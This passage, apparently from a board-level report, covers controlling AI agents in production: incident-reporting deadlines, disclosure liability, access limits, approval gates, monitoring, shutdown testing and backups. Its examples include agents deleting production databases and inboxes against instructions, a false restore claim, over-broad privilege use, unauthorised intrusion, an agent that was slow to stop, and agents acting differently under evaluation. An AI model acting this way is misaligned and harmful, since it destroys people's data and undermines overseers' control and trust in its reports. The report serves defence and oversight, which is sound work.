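The United States is also preparing a reporting rule for critical infrastructure under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) lists deadlines of 72 hours for reporting a substantial incident and 24 hours for reporting a ransom payment. The rule was still pending on 28 September, when Poireault's *US* (2026) described key details as uncertain. Counsel should check whether the final version is out and whom it covers.

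| Rule | Does the agent's deletion trigger it? | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Probably, if material | Investors, by public filing | Four business days after the company finds it material |
| SEC Form 6-K, for foreign companies listed in the US | If material and already public elsewhere | Investors, by public filing | Promptly |
| GDPR, notice to regulators | Yes, unless unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
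| GDPR, notice to individuals | Only if the risk to them is high | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| NIS2 | If the company is in scope and the incident is significant | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report a month later |
| DORA | If a financial firm classifies it as major | Financial regulator | Four hours after classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update 72 hours after the first report; a final report within a month of the update |
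| CIRCIA | Depends on the final rule | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, once the rule is in force |
| US state breach laws | Usually not, because they concern data that someone obtained without permission | Residents, and often the state attorney general | Varies by state |

### Statements made before an incident

Investors can also sue over what a company told them before the deletion. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal antifraud rule, they must show that a statement was misleading on an important point, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result.

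The Conference Board, a business research group, found in an October 2025 report that 72% of S&P 500 companies warned investors about at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. A general warning gives a company little protection if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility.

A company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In early 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the investors' suit go ahead, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The same court reached a similar conclusion about Facebook's risk factors in 2023. Other courts have been more lenient, reasoning that readers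 don't expect a list of future risks to describe the present.

Suppose the retailer's annual report warns that AI agents "could" disrupt its systems, although an agent had taken the order database offline for a day that March. It would be safer to write that an agent has caused an outage and that it may happen again. The retailer doesn't have to describe every near miss, but whoever drafts the warning needs to see the company's log of agent errors.

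Claims about human oversight are riskier, because they describe the present and are easy to check. If the retailer states that a person approves every significant action by its agents, but the maintenance agent can delete a database without approval, the statement is false from the day it is published. In 2024, a judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds but let the agency pursue fraud claims over a website statement that allegedly overstated the company's password and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so it may be less eager to bring similar ones, but private investors can still cite the judge's reasoning.

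*Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) recommends that a named person check every public claim about AI against the latest internal technical assessment before the company makes it. The paper also warns about sentences that mix fact with forecast. US law gives forecasts some protection, but a company may lose it if the same sentence also makes a claim about the present, as in "our agents work under human control and will halve our costs".

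The same check should cover the annual report's description of how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, which the SEC has required since 2023. If the company states that a committee receives regular briefings on AI agents but the minutes record none, shareholders who obtain the minutes can prove the discrepancy.

### The first 72 hours

*Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reported on an ISACA survey of more than 1,800 security professionals, in which 64% said their organisation had never rehearsed an AI incident and 48% had no AI incident playbook or didn't know of one. Some of those organisations are better prepared than these figures suggest, because an ordinary exercise for a lost database covers many of the same steps. It probably wouldn't cover how to stop an agent or where to find a record of its actions.

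For the retailer's Friday evening deletion, a sensible order is:

1. **Preserve the logs.** Engineers suspend automatic log deletion and copy the agent's instructions and actions, along with the database's own records. They also ask the vendors to keep theirs. Restoring the database can overwrite evidence, so they should copy the damaged system first. If that takes two hours, it costs about $50,000 in lost margin, which is cheap if a $20 million insurance claim may depend on the evidence.

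2. **Stop the agent.** This comes first if the agent is still doing damage. Revoking its credential is usually better than deleting the agent or the machine it runs on, because that could destroy the record.

3. **Notify the insurers.** The general counsel does this on Friday night or Saturday morning, before the company hires outside specialists whom the policy may require the insurer to approve.

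4. **Assess materiality.** The officers meet on Saturday, as soon as engineers can tell them about the backups, and record their reasons. Anyone who knows about the incident should stop trading the company's shares, and nobody should brief selected investors privately. If the officers decide on Sunday that the loss is material, the Form 8-K is due on Thursday.

5. **Notify the authorities.** If NIS2 applies, the early warning is due by 8 p.m. on Saturday. The fuller NIS2 notification and the GDPR notice are due by 8 p.m. on Monday.

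The last two steps will overlap. A retailer covered by NIS2 may have to send its early warning before its officers have decided whether to file a Form 8-K, and a bank under DORA might file its first report on Friday night. Neither should wait for a materiality decision, because materiality is a separate legal question.

One person should keep a dated list of what the company knows and doesn't know, and everyone who writes to an insurer, a regulator or investors should work from it. The agent's explanation should go on the list only after engineers have checked it against the logs. The output of Replit's agent included a false claim that a restore would not work, and a company that repeated such a claim in a public filing would soon have to correct it.

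## Questions to ask about access and approval

Directors can judge whether an agent's access is safe without reading permission files, by asking management five questions and requesting evidence with each answer. The best evidence comes from the live systems, such as an exported list of permissions or a record of a payment the system refused. A policy document shows only what the company intended, and a vendor's summary may not show even that. APRA found that boards relied too much on vendor summaries.

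### 1. Which agents can take an irreversible action in production today, and who owns each?

This question tests whether management knows where its worst losses could come from. Management should be able to produce a page of the agent register that lists each agent's irreversible action, technical owner and accountable business sponsor, and that an engineer has recently checked against the live systems. The retailer's page would include the maintenance and refund agents.

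If management answers that no agent is authorised to delete production data, the board can ask, "What credentials could each agent find from where it runs, and what could it delete with them?" PocketOS could have given the same answer as management just before its production data was deleted.

The main protection is to separate test systems from production. An agent working on a test copy should have no network connection to the live database and no access to live credentials, so that its mistakes affect only the copy. An engineer can prove this to the board by trying to open the live database from the agent's test environment and showing that the attempt fails.

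Even careful people get the separation wrong. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four coding agents in sealed environments and found afterwards that the set-up had left four AI vendors' access keys where every agent could read them. No agent used another vendor's key, but in one run an agent printed all four.

### 2. What is the most that one agent could delete, change or pay before anything stops it?

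The answer should include a number for each agent and the name of the system that enforces it. For the retailer's refund agent, the number is $120,000 over an unwatched weekend with the $2,000 hourly cap.

A spending limit caps the money an agent can move, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in a given time. The receiving system enforces both by keeping a running total for the agent's credential and rejecting any request that would push the total over the limit. The limit has to cover all copies of an agent together. If the refund agent can start ten copies of itself, each with its own cap of $2,000 an hour, the retailer could lose $20,000 an hour.

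A rate limit does not stop a single command that deletes a whole database. To prevent that, the company has to remove the permission or delay the deletion long enough for someone to cancel it.

The answer "It has never refunded more than $3,000 in a day" is evasive because it describes the agent's past behaviour, not a limit. A director could then ask what would stop the agent if nobody were watching, and when someone last tested that safeguard. Knight Capital's $2 million account limit would have failed such a test. Good evidence would be a log showing that an engineer requested an excessive refund using the agent's credential and the payment system refused it.

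### 3. Does each agent have its own identity and narrow, expiring credentials, or does it borrow an employee's?

This question is about least privilege. In a well-designed system, the refund agent has its own identity and no permanent password. When it starts a job, it requests a token from a credential service. The service verifies the agent's identity and issues a token that covers only refunds of up to $500. The token expires after, say, 15 minutes, so a thief who steals it an hour later can't use it.

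Companies can't rely on an agent to use broad access sparingly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a 2025 paper, notes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. *FORTIS* (2026), a test of how agents choose among tools, found that leading models tend to pick more powerful tools than the task requires, sometimes merely because the weaker tool lacked an optional feature.

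The design of an agent's software can also give the agent too much access. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) traced many of the oversteps by the coding tool OpenHands to a file interface that keeps write access even when the task only requires reading. In one group of tasks, OpenHands made file changes that broke the task's limits in up to 30% of cases.

Management should bring a list showing each agent's permissions, which of them it has used in the past 90 days, and when its credentials expire. Engineers can usually remove unused permissions. Some older systems can't issue narrow or short-lived credentials, and management should name those systems and explain what limits the agent instead.

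If management says "Our agents follow the same access rules as our staff," it may mean that the agents log in as staff. A director can check by picking one agent and asking to see an entry from yesterday's log. If the entry shows only an employee's name, the agent is using that employee's access.

### 4. Which actions need a second person, and is that enforced by the system or only written in the agent's instructions?

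To enforce approval, a company puts a gate, a piece of ordinary software, between the agent and the live system. The gate checks each request from the agent against a list. If the agent asks to delete a database, the gate holds the request and alerts a named person, who approves or rejects it through a separate login. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design of this kind, in which the agent can't choose its own rules, pretend to be another agent or bypass the gate. The gate works only if the agent can't reach the live system another way, for example by finding a credential for the database itself.

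A model reads an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" as text, along with the task and any files it has opened. The instruction makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but nothing checks the output before the agent acts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

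A model can recognise a danger and still go ahead. *SEAM* (2026) asked models that operate computers whether a harmful task should stop at a given screen, and separately had them carry out the task. On tasks where a model had answered that it should stop, it still went ahead in 16% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that coding agents' compliance varies sharply between written instructions, so a board can't rely on the average for a whole file of rules to judge whether an agent will follow the one that protects the company's database.

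Dhuri's experiment compared written rules with a gate. The agents could call a test service that included forbidden routes, one of them destructive. Behind the gate, agents tried something forbidden in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. With no gate and an unrelated file in place of the rules, agents sent a forbidden request to the service in seven of 45 runs, and the service refused only three. These samples are small. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri also never tested the rules file without the gate on those routes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rules achieve on their own.

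Written instructions are worth having because they can reduce how often an agent attempts something harmful. In all five runs without the rules file, one agent used an access token it had found, but with the file, no found token reached the service. However, one of the rules conflicted with the assigned tasks, and the score of an agent that followed it fell from 99% to 68% on Dhuri's hidden tests. A board should not rely on written instructions when it estimates the worst case.

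If management says there is a human in the loop, the board can ask, "If the agent ignored its instructions, what would stop the action?" Good evidence is a recent test in which the system refused an unapproved deletion request made with the agent's credential. Amazon's approval rule would have failed this test in December 2025.

### 5. Who can widen an agent's access, and how many exceptions are open?

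An agent's access can grow from narrow to very wide in the year after launch, because people add permissions to solve urgent problems and rarely remove them. Directors can use this question to check whether the answers to the other four will still be true next quarter.

No agent should be able to widen its own access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, describes an incident at Anthropic in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it.

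Employees also widen access, often with a single click. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may be tired of being asked.

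*If Agents Were Angels* sensibly suggests that the owner of the data set a limit that the rules for each agent can lower but not raise. At the retailer, the finance department might set the refund limit at $500. The customer service team could reduce it to $200 for a new agent but couldn't raise it to $1,000.

Management should be able to name the few people who can raise a ceiling, and none of them should have a budget that benefits from the agent. It should also have a list of open exceptions with the reason, approver and expiry date for each. "Changes go through our normal process" doesn't answer the question. A director could ask how many exceptions are past their expiry date and who approved the oldest. If management reports no exceptions, it may not be recording them.

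### Why people approve by habit

An approval step can require a person to click "approve", but it can't ensure that they read the request. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval. To test this, Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

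Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default in its product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. An engineer guarding an employer's live database would probably be more careful, but may see far more than 50 requests in a week.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the real work of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study didn't measure code quality directly.

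Unclear requests make the habit of automatic approval worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

Approvers seem to prevent far more harm when they have better information. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), harm occurred in 44% of dangerous runs when approvers saw only the command, but in 1% when they also saw evidence of its effects. The approvers appear to have been AI models, so people may benefit less. Still, a tired engineer is more likely to refuse a request to "permanently delete 4 million orders and every backup" than a request to "run cleanup.sh".

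### Approving everything or only irreversible actions

If a person approves everything an agent does, most of that effort is probably wasted on actions that can be undone, though it may make the board feel safer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of about a million sampled actions by the company's customers' agents appeared irreversible. An AI model classified the actions, and other companies' agents may differ, but the table applies that share to the retailer, assuming its agents take 10,000 actions a week.

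| | Approve everything | Approve only irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a week | 10,000 | 80 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total time a week | 83 hours | Under 7 hours |
| Main weakness | Approvers stop reading | Harmful actions that look reversible go through |

With selective approval, the retailer spends ten times as long on each request and still saves more than 76 hours a week. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the system sent the reviewer every request, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test it on real people.

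Yan's experiment with real people gives reason not to expect too much from fewer requests. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How the assistant got permission | Requests per person | Share of overreaching requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved every action | 18 | 40% |
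| An automated check passed some actions and referred the rest | 10 | 46% |
| The person set standing rules in advance | 11 | 67% |

The automated check referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, and people still approved nearly half of them. The standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask me" for most kinds of action and then approved the requests. The tasks were everyday chores with nothing real at stake, and the drop from 18 requests to 10 is tiny compared with the retailer's drop from 10,000 to 80. But the experiment shows that a company can't assume people will refuse a bad request just because they see fewer requests.

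The retailer can test its approvers by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request to delete something important and recording how often they refuse it. The board would learn more from that refusal rate than from the number of approvals. People also seem to judge whole plans more critically than single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, so an approver might review the maintenance agent's plan before the agent starts work and then review any deletion separately.

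Selective approval is better, provided other limits cover the actions that don't need approval. For example, the stock agent's errors are too small to require approval, but a daily limit on its changes would reduce the damage.

Many companies already work this way. At the self-driving company Nuro, an engineer built a tool that automatically approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. But an automated check isn't enough for the worst cases. In a comment on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's check would still miss 11% of dangerous commands, and preferred to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. Removing that access is the safer approach for an action that could cost the retailer $25 million.

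### The joint guidance and the case for wider access

The most authoritative advice on access is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber agencies from five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate and CISA, released on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented case.

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
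|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A support agent relies on old permission checks after an attacker takes over one of its tools |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody intended, or someone manipulates it | An agent that installs security updates also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to |
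| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | Agents overload a system, then accept each other's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace who or what caused an action | A payment goes wrong after several agents shared the work |

The five questions in this section are mainly about privilege and design. The agencies advise against broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems.

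The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. They also recommend human approval before an agent deletes critical records, and temporary credentials for privileged actions. Neither would be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. DIGIT reported that Britain's cyber agency, in interim advice in August, acknowledged that some agents may have access to production. A reasonable reading is that companies should start with low-risk work and never give agents broad access.

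The business case for wider access is mostly about speed. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check produce about 25% more code changes. Teams that adopt it may have been more productive already, and more changes don't necessarily add more value, but engineers do lose time when they have to approve every step. Anthropic also argues that people give agents less autonomy than the models can handle.

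These are good reasons to interrupt agents less often, but not to give them more power to destroy things. Suppose the maintenance agent asks to delete something ten times a week, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each request. Approval would cost the retailer $13,000 a year. With the backups still in the agent's reach, destructive deletions cost an expected $815,000 a year. Preventing only one in twenty of them would save about $41,000, so approval would still pay for itself.

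Delays can change that calculation. If the database fails at 2 a.m. and the agent waits an hour for someone to approve a fix, the retailer loses $25,000 in margin. But the retailer could let the agent restart servers or switch to a standby copy without approval, because engineers can reverse both, and still require a person's consent before it deletes anything. Anthropic, which has strong commercial reasons to favour autonomy, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

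## Questions to ask about monitoring, shutdown and recovery

Access limits and approvals won't stop every wrong action, so a board also needs to know how soon someone would notice one, whether that person could stop the agent, and whether the company could undo the damage. EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a 'heartbeat'* (2026) advises boards to have management show them, within 90 days, a kill switch, ways to undo changes, a rehearsed incident plan and detailed logs. EY sells advice on AI controls, but it is right that management should demonstrate these controls instead of describing them.

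### Detection time and damage time

Monitoring reduces a loss only if someone can act before most of the damage is done. Suppose the retailer speeds up its refund agent from 40 refunds an hour to 40 a minute to clear a backlog after the holidays. An engineer removes the $2,000 hourly cap because the agent would reach it within a minute. The agent then starts refunding the wrong customers, at $50 each, and the loss grows by $2,000 a minute. The retailer loses $20,000 if a reviewer stops the agent after ten minutes, and $960,000 if nobody looks until the next morning, eight hours later.

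The same ten-minute review would do almost nothing about a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Engineers could start recovery sooner, but saving an hour would reduce the retailer's $1.75 million loss by only $25,000 in margin. A delay before the deletion takes effect, or a backup that the agent can't reach, would help far more.

| What the agent does | Time to serious damage | What a ten-minute review achieves | What else the company needs |
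|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the order database | Seconds | An earlier start on recovery | A delay before deletion, and separate backups |
| Issues 40 wrong refunds a minute | Minutes to hours | Limits the loss to about $20,000 | A cap in the payment system |
| Enters slightly wrong stock counts | Weeks | Probably nothing, because each change looks normal | Regular counts in the warehouse, and old backups |

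Management should work out how long each high-ranking agent would need to cause a loss the board won't accept. If the limit for wrong refunds is $50,000, the company has 25 minutes to detect the problem and stop the agent. If it can't do that reliably, it should restore the cap at a level that suits the faster agent.

### What automated monitors add

People can't review thousands of actions within minutes, so fast detection depends on software. The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as an alert when refunds exceed 100 an hour. Others compare an agent's activity with its usual pattern, or use a second AI model to judge whether the agent did what someone asked. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated screening and investigation, followed by a human response. Few companies need that many layers, but it makes sense to run cheap checks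 on everything and save the expensive ones for suspicious cases.

Some monitors report a problem only after it is over. In March, OpenAI's system reviewed its coding agents' sessions after they had ended, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). If the retailer monitored its refund agent this way and a session lasted eight hours, it would get the alert after losing the $960,000. A director should therefore ask whether a monitor can pause the agent or only send an alert.

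False alarms are another weakness. Suppose the retailer's agents take 10,000 actions a week, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 2% of the harmless actions. Staff would receive about 209 alerts a week, about 200 of them false. After a month, they may well dismiss the real ones too, much as people do with approval requests. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would probably miss more of the harmful actions.

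A monitor can also miss a mistake that looks normal. A mistaken refund to a customer who was charged once looks the same as a correct refund to one who was charged twice, unless the monitor checks the payment records itself. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model, they may both misread the same email. The Australian Signals Directorate says that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs appear legitimate, which delays detection.

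AI developers have had trouble monitoring their own systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' live systems without authorisation, one of which had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), an outside review by Rein and Kaufman, also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

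### 1. What share of agent actions in production is logged and reviewed, by what, and how quickly?

A log limits a loss only if a person or an automated monitor reads it in time, so management should give separate figures for how many actions are logged, how many are reviewed and how soon the review happens. The retailer might report that its payment system logs every refund, an automated monitor checks all of them within a minute, and a person checks 50 a week.

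The reply "We log everything" answers only the first part of the question. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents produce very large and often repetitive logs, which makes it hard to find the entries that matter. A director could ask which alert last led someone to stop or correct an agent, and how long after the mistake it arrived. If no alert ever has, either the agents are very reliable or nobody is acting on the alerts.

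Good evidence would come from an auditor checking whether every refund that the payment system made in one day with the agent's credential appears in the agent's log. A missing refund means that the agent can act without leaving a record in the monitored log. The Directorate considers this a real risk because the tools an agent uses may operate outside the monitored area.

Few companies seem to fully track their agents' actions. Only 12.5% did in a survey by the security vendor Salt Security, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*. Salt Security benefits from alarming figures, and full tracking is a demanding standard. A company that tracks every action of its five most dangerous agents is in a better position than one that tracks 90% of all actions but misses the maintenance agent.

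### 2. Could we reconstruct who authorised an action, what the agent read and what it did, from records the agent cannot alter?

After a loss, the company has to explain the cause to insurers, regulators and perhaps a court. In that explanation, companies most easily overlook what the agent read. A list of wrong refunds would look the same whether the agent followed an attacker's instructions hidden in a customer's email or misread an ordinary email.

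The agent should not write or store this record. Ordinary software around the agent can record each instruction, document and request, and send the record to a separate account that the agent's credential can't change. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to give agents no write access to logs and to require a person's approval before any logs are deleted. It also recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

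Many companies would struggle to answer this question. Magee (2026), a director of WD-40, argues in an article for directors, *Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow*, that most management teams can't reconstruct what an agent did in a financial transaction. A survey of 681 European professionals partly supports this. In Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* (2026), 42% were confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI failure, and only 11% were completely confident.

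A director can test the answer by choosing one refund from last month's list and asking someone outside the agent's team to trace it that afternoon. The trace should show the customer's request, the pages the agent opened, the person or rule that authorised the refund, and the payment itself. The director should pick the refund, because management would naturally choose one with a complete record.

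"The agent can explain its decisions" is a poor answer because the explanation may be false, as it was at Replit. A director can follow up by asking whether staff could complete the trace with the agent switched off, and how long the company keeps the logs. If the stock agent's errors take two months to discover, logs kept for 30 days won't show how they began.

Complete logs create a risk because a record of everything the support agent read is also a second copy of a lot of customer data, which someone could steal. The company should restrict access to the logs and delete them on a fixed schedule, unless an incident requires keeping them.

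### 3. Who can stop an agent, how long does it take, and when was that last tested?

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields. It found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour (*AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). An hour's delay would cost the retailer $120,000 in wrong refunds. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

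Fewer than half of chief executives told EY that they could shut down an agent immediately, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026). EY also found that 99% of organisations using agents had had an incident or near miss, though this is less alarming than it sounds because almost anything can count as a near miss.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows why management should time the whole process. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the problem began and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff ended the run manually about two and a half hours after the alert. On that timetable, the retailer's refund agent would have paid out $24,000 before the alert and another $300,000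 after it, so a faster monitor would have saved the retailer very little.

To stop an agent, engineers may have to halt every copy of it and any other agents it has started, cancel the work it has queued, and revoke its credentials. Some systems accept a revoked token until it expires, so a token with 15 minutes left could allow another $30,000 of refunds. The quickest reliable method may be to have the payment system reject everything from that agent. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* warns that agents may keep their access if an organisation doesn't decommission them properly.

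The person on duty needs the authority to stop an agent without asking anyone. An engineer who has to wake an executive at 3 a.m. will be tempted to wait for more evidence. The company should also agree in advance not to blame people for ordering shutdowns that turn out to be unnecessary. But some jobs, such as moving a database between servers, are dangerous to interrupt halfway, so management should decide beforehand at which points the agent can stop safely.

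If management answers "We have a kill switch", a director could ask who last used it, at what time of day, and how many more actions the agent took afterwards. A retailer could test this by setting a copy of its refund agent to send one-cent refunds to the company's own accounts on a Saturday night, without warning staff, and measuring the time from the first wrong refund to the last. A test on a Tuesday morning, with the whole team waiting for it, would produce a much shorter time but be less informative for the board.

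### 4. Can we restore from backups the agent cannot reach, and how long did the last full restoration take?

A separate backup makes the retailer's $25 million loss about ten times less likely, so the board should have proof that the backup is separate. An engineer can provide this proof by trying to delete a backup made for the test with the maintenance agent's credential and showing that the attempt fails. The engineer should repeat the test with any other credential the agent could find.

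The second half of the question concerns the cost of an ordinary deletion. The retailer's estimate assumes a 30-hour outage. If the last recovery test took 41 hours, the extra 11 hours would cost $275,000 and raise the loss to just over $2 million. The test should measure the time until customers can place orders again, because copying the data back may take only six of the 41 hours. Engineers spend the rest reconnecting systems and rebuilding the orders that arrived after the last backup. If the retailer makes one backup a day, it could lose the records of up to $2 million in orders.

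Companies often answer that their backups complete successfully every night, which means only that they made copies. A director could ask when engineers last ran the order system from one of those copies. Good evidence would be a dated record of a full restoration, including the steps that went wrong.

Recovering from slow errors like the stock agent's requires backups made before the first error, and engineers will need the logs to find out when the records were last correct.

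The company may have to restore the agent as well as the data. If a model update caused the agent to delete a database, it could do so again after engineers rebuild the database and restart the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return an agent to known good behaviour. A company that rents its model should ask the vendor how long the previous version will stay available.

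### Keeping people who can do the work by hand

Restoring a service takes people who know how, and a company can lose that knowledge without noticing. If the maintenance agent has handled every database fault for two years, the engineers who used to do it may have left or forgotten the details. Those who remain would have to relearn the job during an outage that costs $25,000 an hour. They may also be unable to use the agent, since it might have caused the outage.

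A company can lose its agents for reasons unrelated to its own controls, such as a vendor outage or government intervention. Stan describes a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the US Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that such a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and that organisations need a plan for it.

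The retailer's plan could begin with staffing. If its refund agent handles 40 refunds an hour and a trained person can handle ten, the retailer needs four people per shift to replace it, or a decision about which refunds can wait. For the database, two engineers could restore a test copy twice a year from written instructions, without AI. If each exercise takes them two days at $100 an hour each, the cost is $6,400 a year, about the same as a 15-minute outage. The engineers should take turns so that the knowledge doesn't depend on one person, and keep the instructions outside the system they may have to rebuild.

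*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that 71% of organisations had not run an AI incident exercise, a somewhat higher figure than in Hinton's account of ISACA's findings. A board that asks when the last exercise took place will often hear that there hasn't been one.

### 5. Who outside the team has tested these controls, and what did they find?

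The engineers who built a control tend to test it against the failures they thought of when they built it, and they have an interest in the result. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular third-party reviews where agents have privileged access, and exercises in which testers try to make agents misbehave or get past their safeguards. It warns that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation, so testers should make their tests look like ordinary work where they can.

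Engineers from another department could run the shutdown test and internal audit could trace the refunds, so an outside firm isn't always necessary. But APRA found that many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess agents, so the retailer should probably hire specialists for its most dangerous ones. The risk committee should approve what the specialists test and receive their report directly, because managers who commission a review can leave out the difficult systems.

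The AI vendor's security certificate, which management may cite, covers the vendor's systems and does not show whether the retailer gave its maintenance agent access to the backups. Directors should ask for the testers' own report, including any tests that management did not allow. They can then ask which findings are still open and whether the testers checked the repairs. If the report has no findings, directors should ask how hard the testers tried.

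### A one-page quarterly report

A risk committee can't ask all five questions in full at every meeting, but a page with eight measures would show it what has changed since it last met. The thresholds below are judgements that suit the retailer, and another company would set its own.

| Measure | Tell the committee chair if | How management could make it look good |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions in the live systems' records that also appear in the monitored logs | Below 99%, or any gap for a top-ranked agent | Leave out agents that aren't on the register |
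| Planted harmful actions that the monitor missed | More than one in ten | Plant only obvious ones |
| Slowest shutdown test, from first wrong action to last | Over 25 minutes | Warn the staff, or start the clock at the alert |
| Randomly chosen actions that staff could not trace | Any | Let the agent's own team choose them |
| Agents able to reach the backups | Any | Check only the access the company granted, and ignore keys an agent could find |
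| Length and date of the last full restoration by hand | Over 30 hours, or more than six months ago | Restore one small database, or time only the copying |
| Errors and near misses per 10,000 actions | Twice last quarter's rate, or any irreversible error | Define "near miss" narrowly, or add many harmless actions |
| Serious findings from outside testers that are past their deadline | Any | Downgrade the finding or move the deadline |

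When a measure crosses its threshold, management should tell the chair within a day rather than wait for the next meeting. The page should also show the previous four quarters, using the same definitions throughout. Internal audit can discourage flattering figures by recalculating one measure each quarter without announcing in advance which one.

The count of errors and near misses needs the most careful reading, since it may rise because the agents are getting worse or because staff have become better at noticing and reporting mistakes. If managers' bonuses depend on a low count, they will probably report fewer near misses, and the company will lose its best data on how often things go wrong. The board would do better to reward prompt reporting.

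The committee should rank missed thresholds by the loss each could cause. Suppose the retailer's page shows that a shutdown test took 40 minutes, a restoration took 41 hours and one agent can reach the backups. The slow shutdown could add $30,000 to the loss from a run of wrong refunds, and the slow restoration could add about $275,000 to the loss from a deletion. The agent's access to the backups could cost the retailer $25 million, so the committee should discuss it first.

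## In what order the leadership should act

A company should start with the cheap, quick fixes that do most to prevent its worst loss, even if it doesn't yet know exactly how large that loss is. The retailer should therefore move its backups in the first two weeks and leave its vendor contracts until the third month. Each step below has one owner and a completion test that someone outside the owner's team can check.

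| Deadline | Step | Owner | Product | Complete when |
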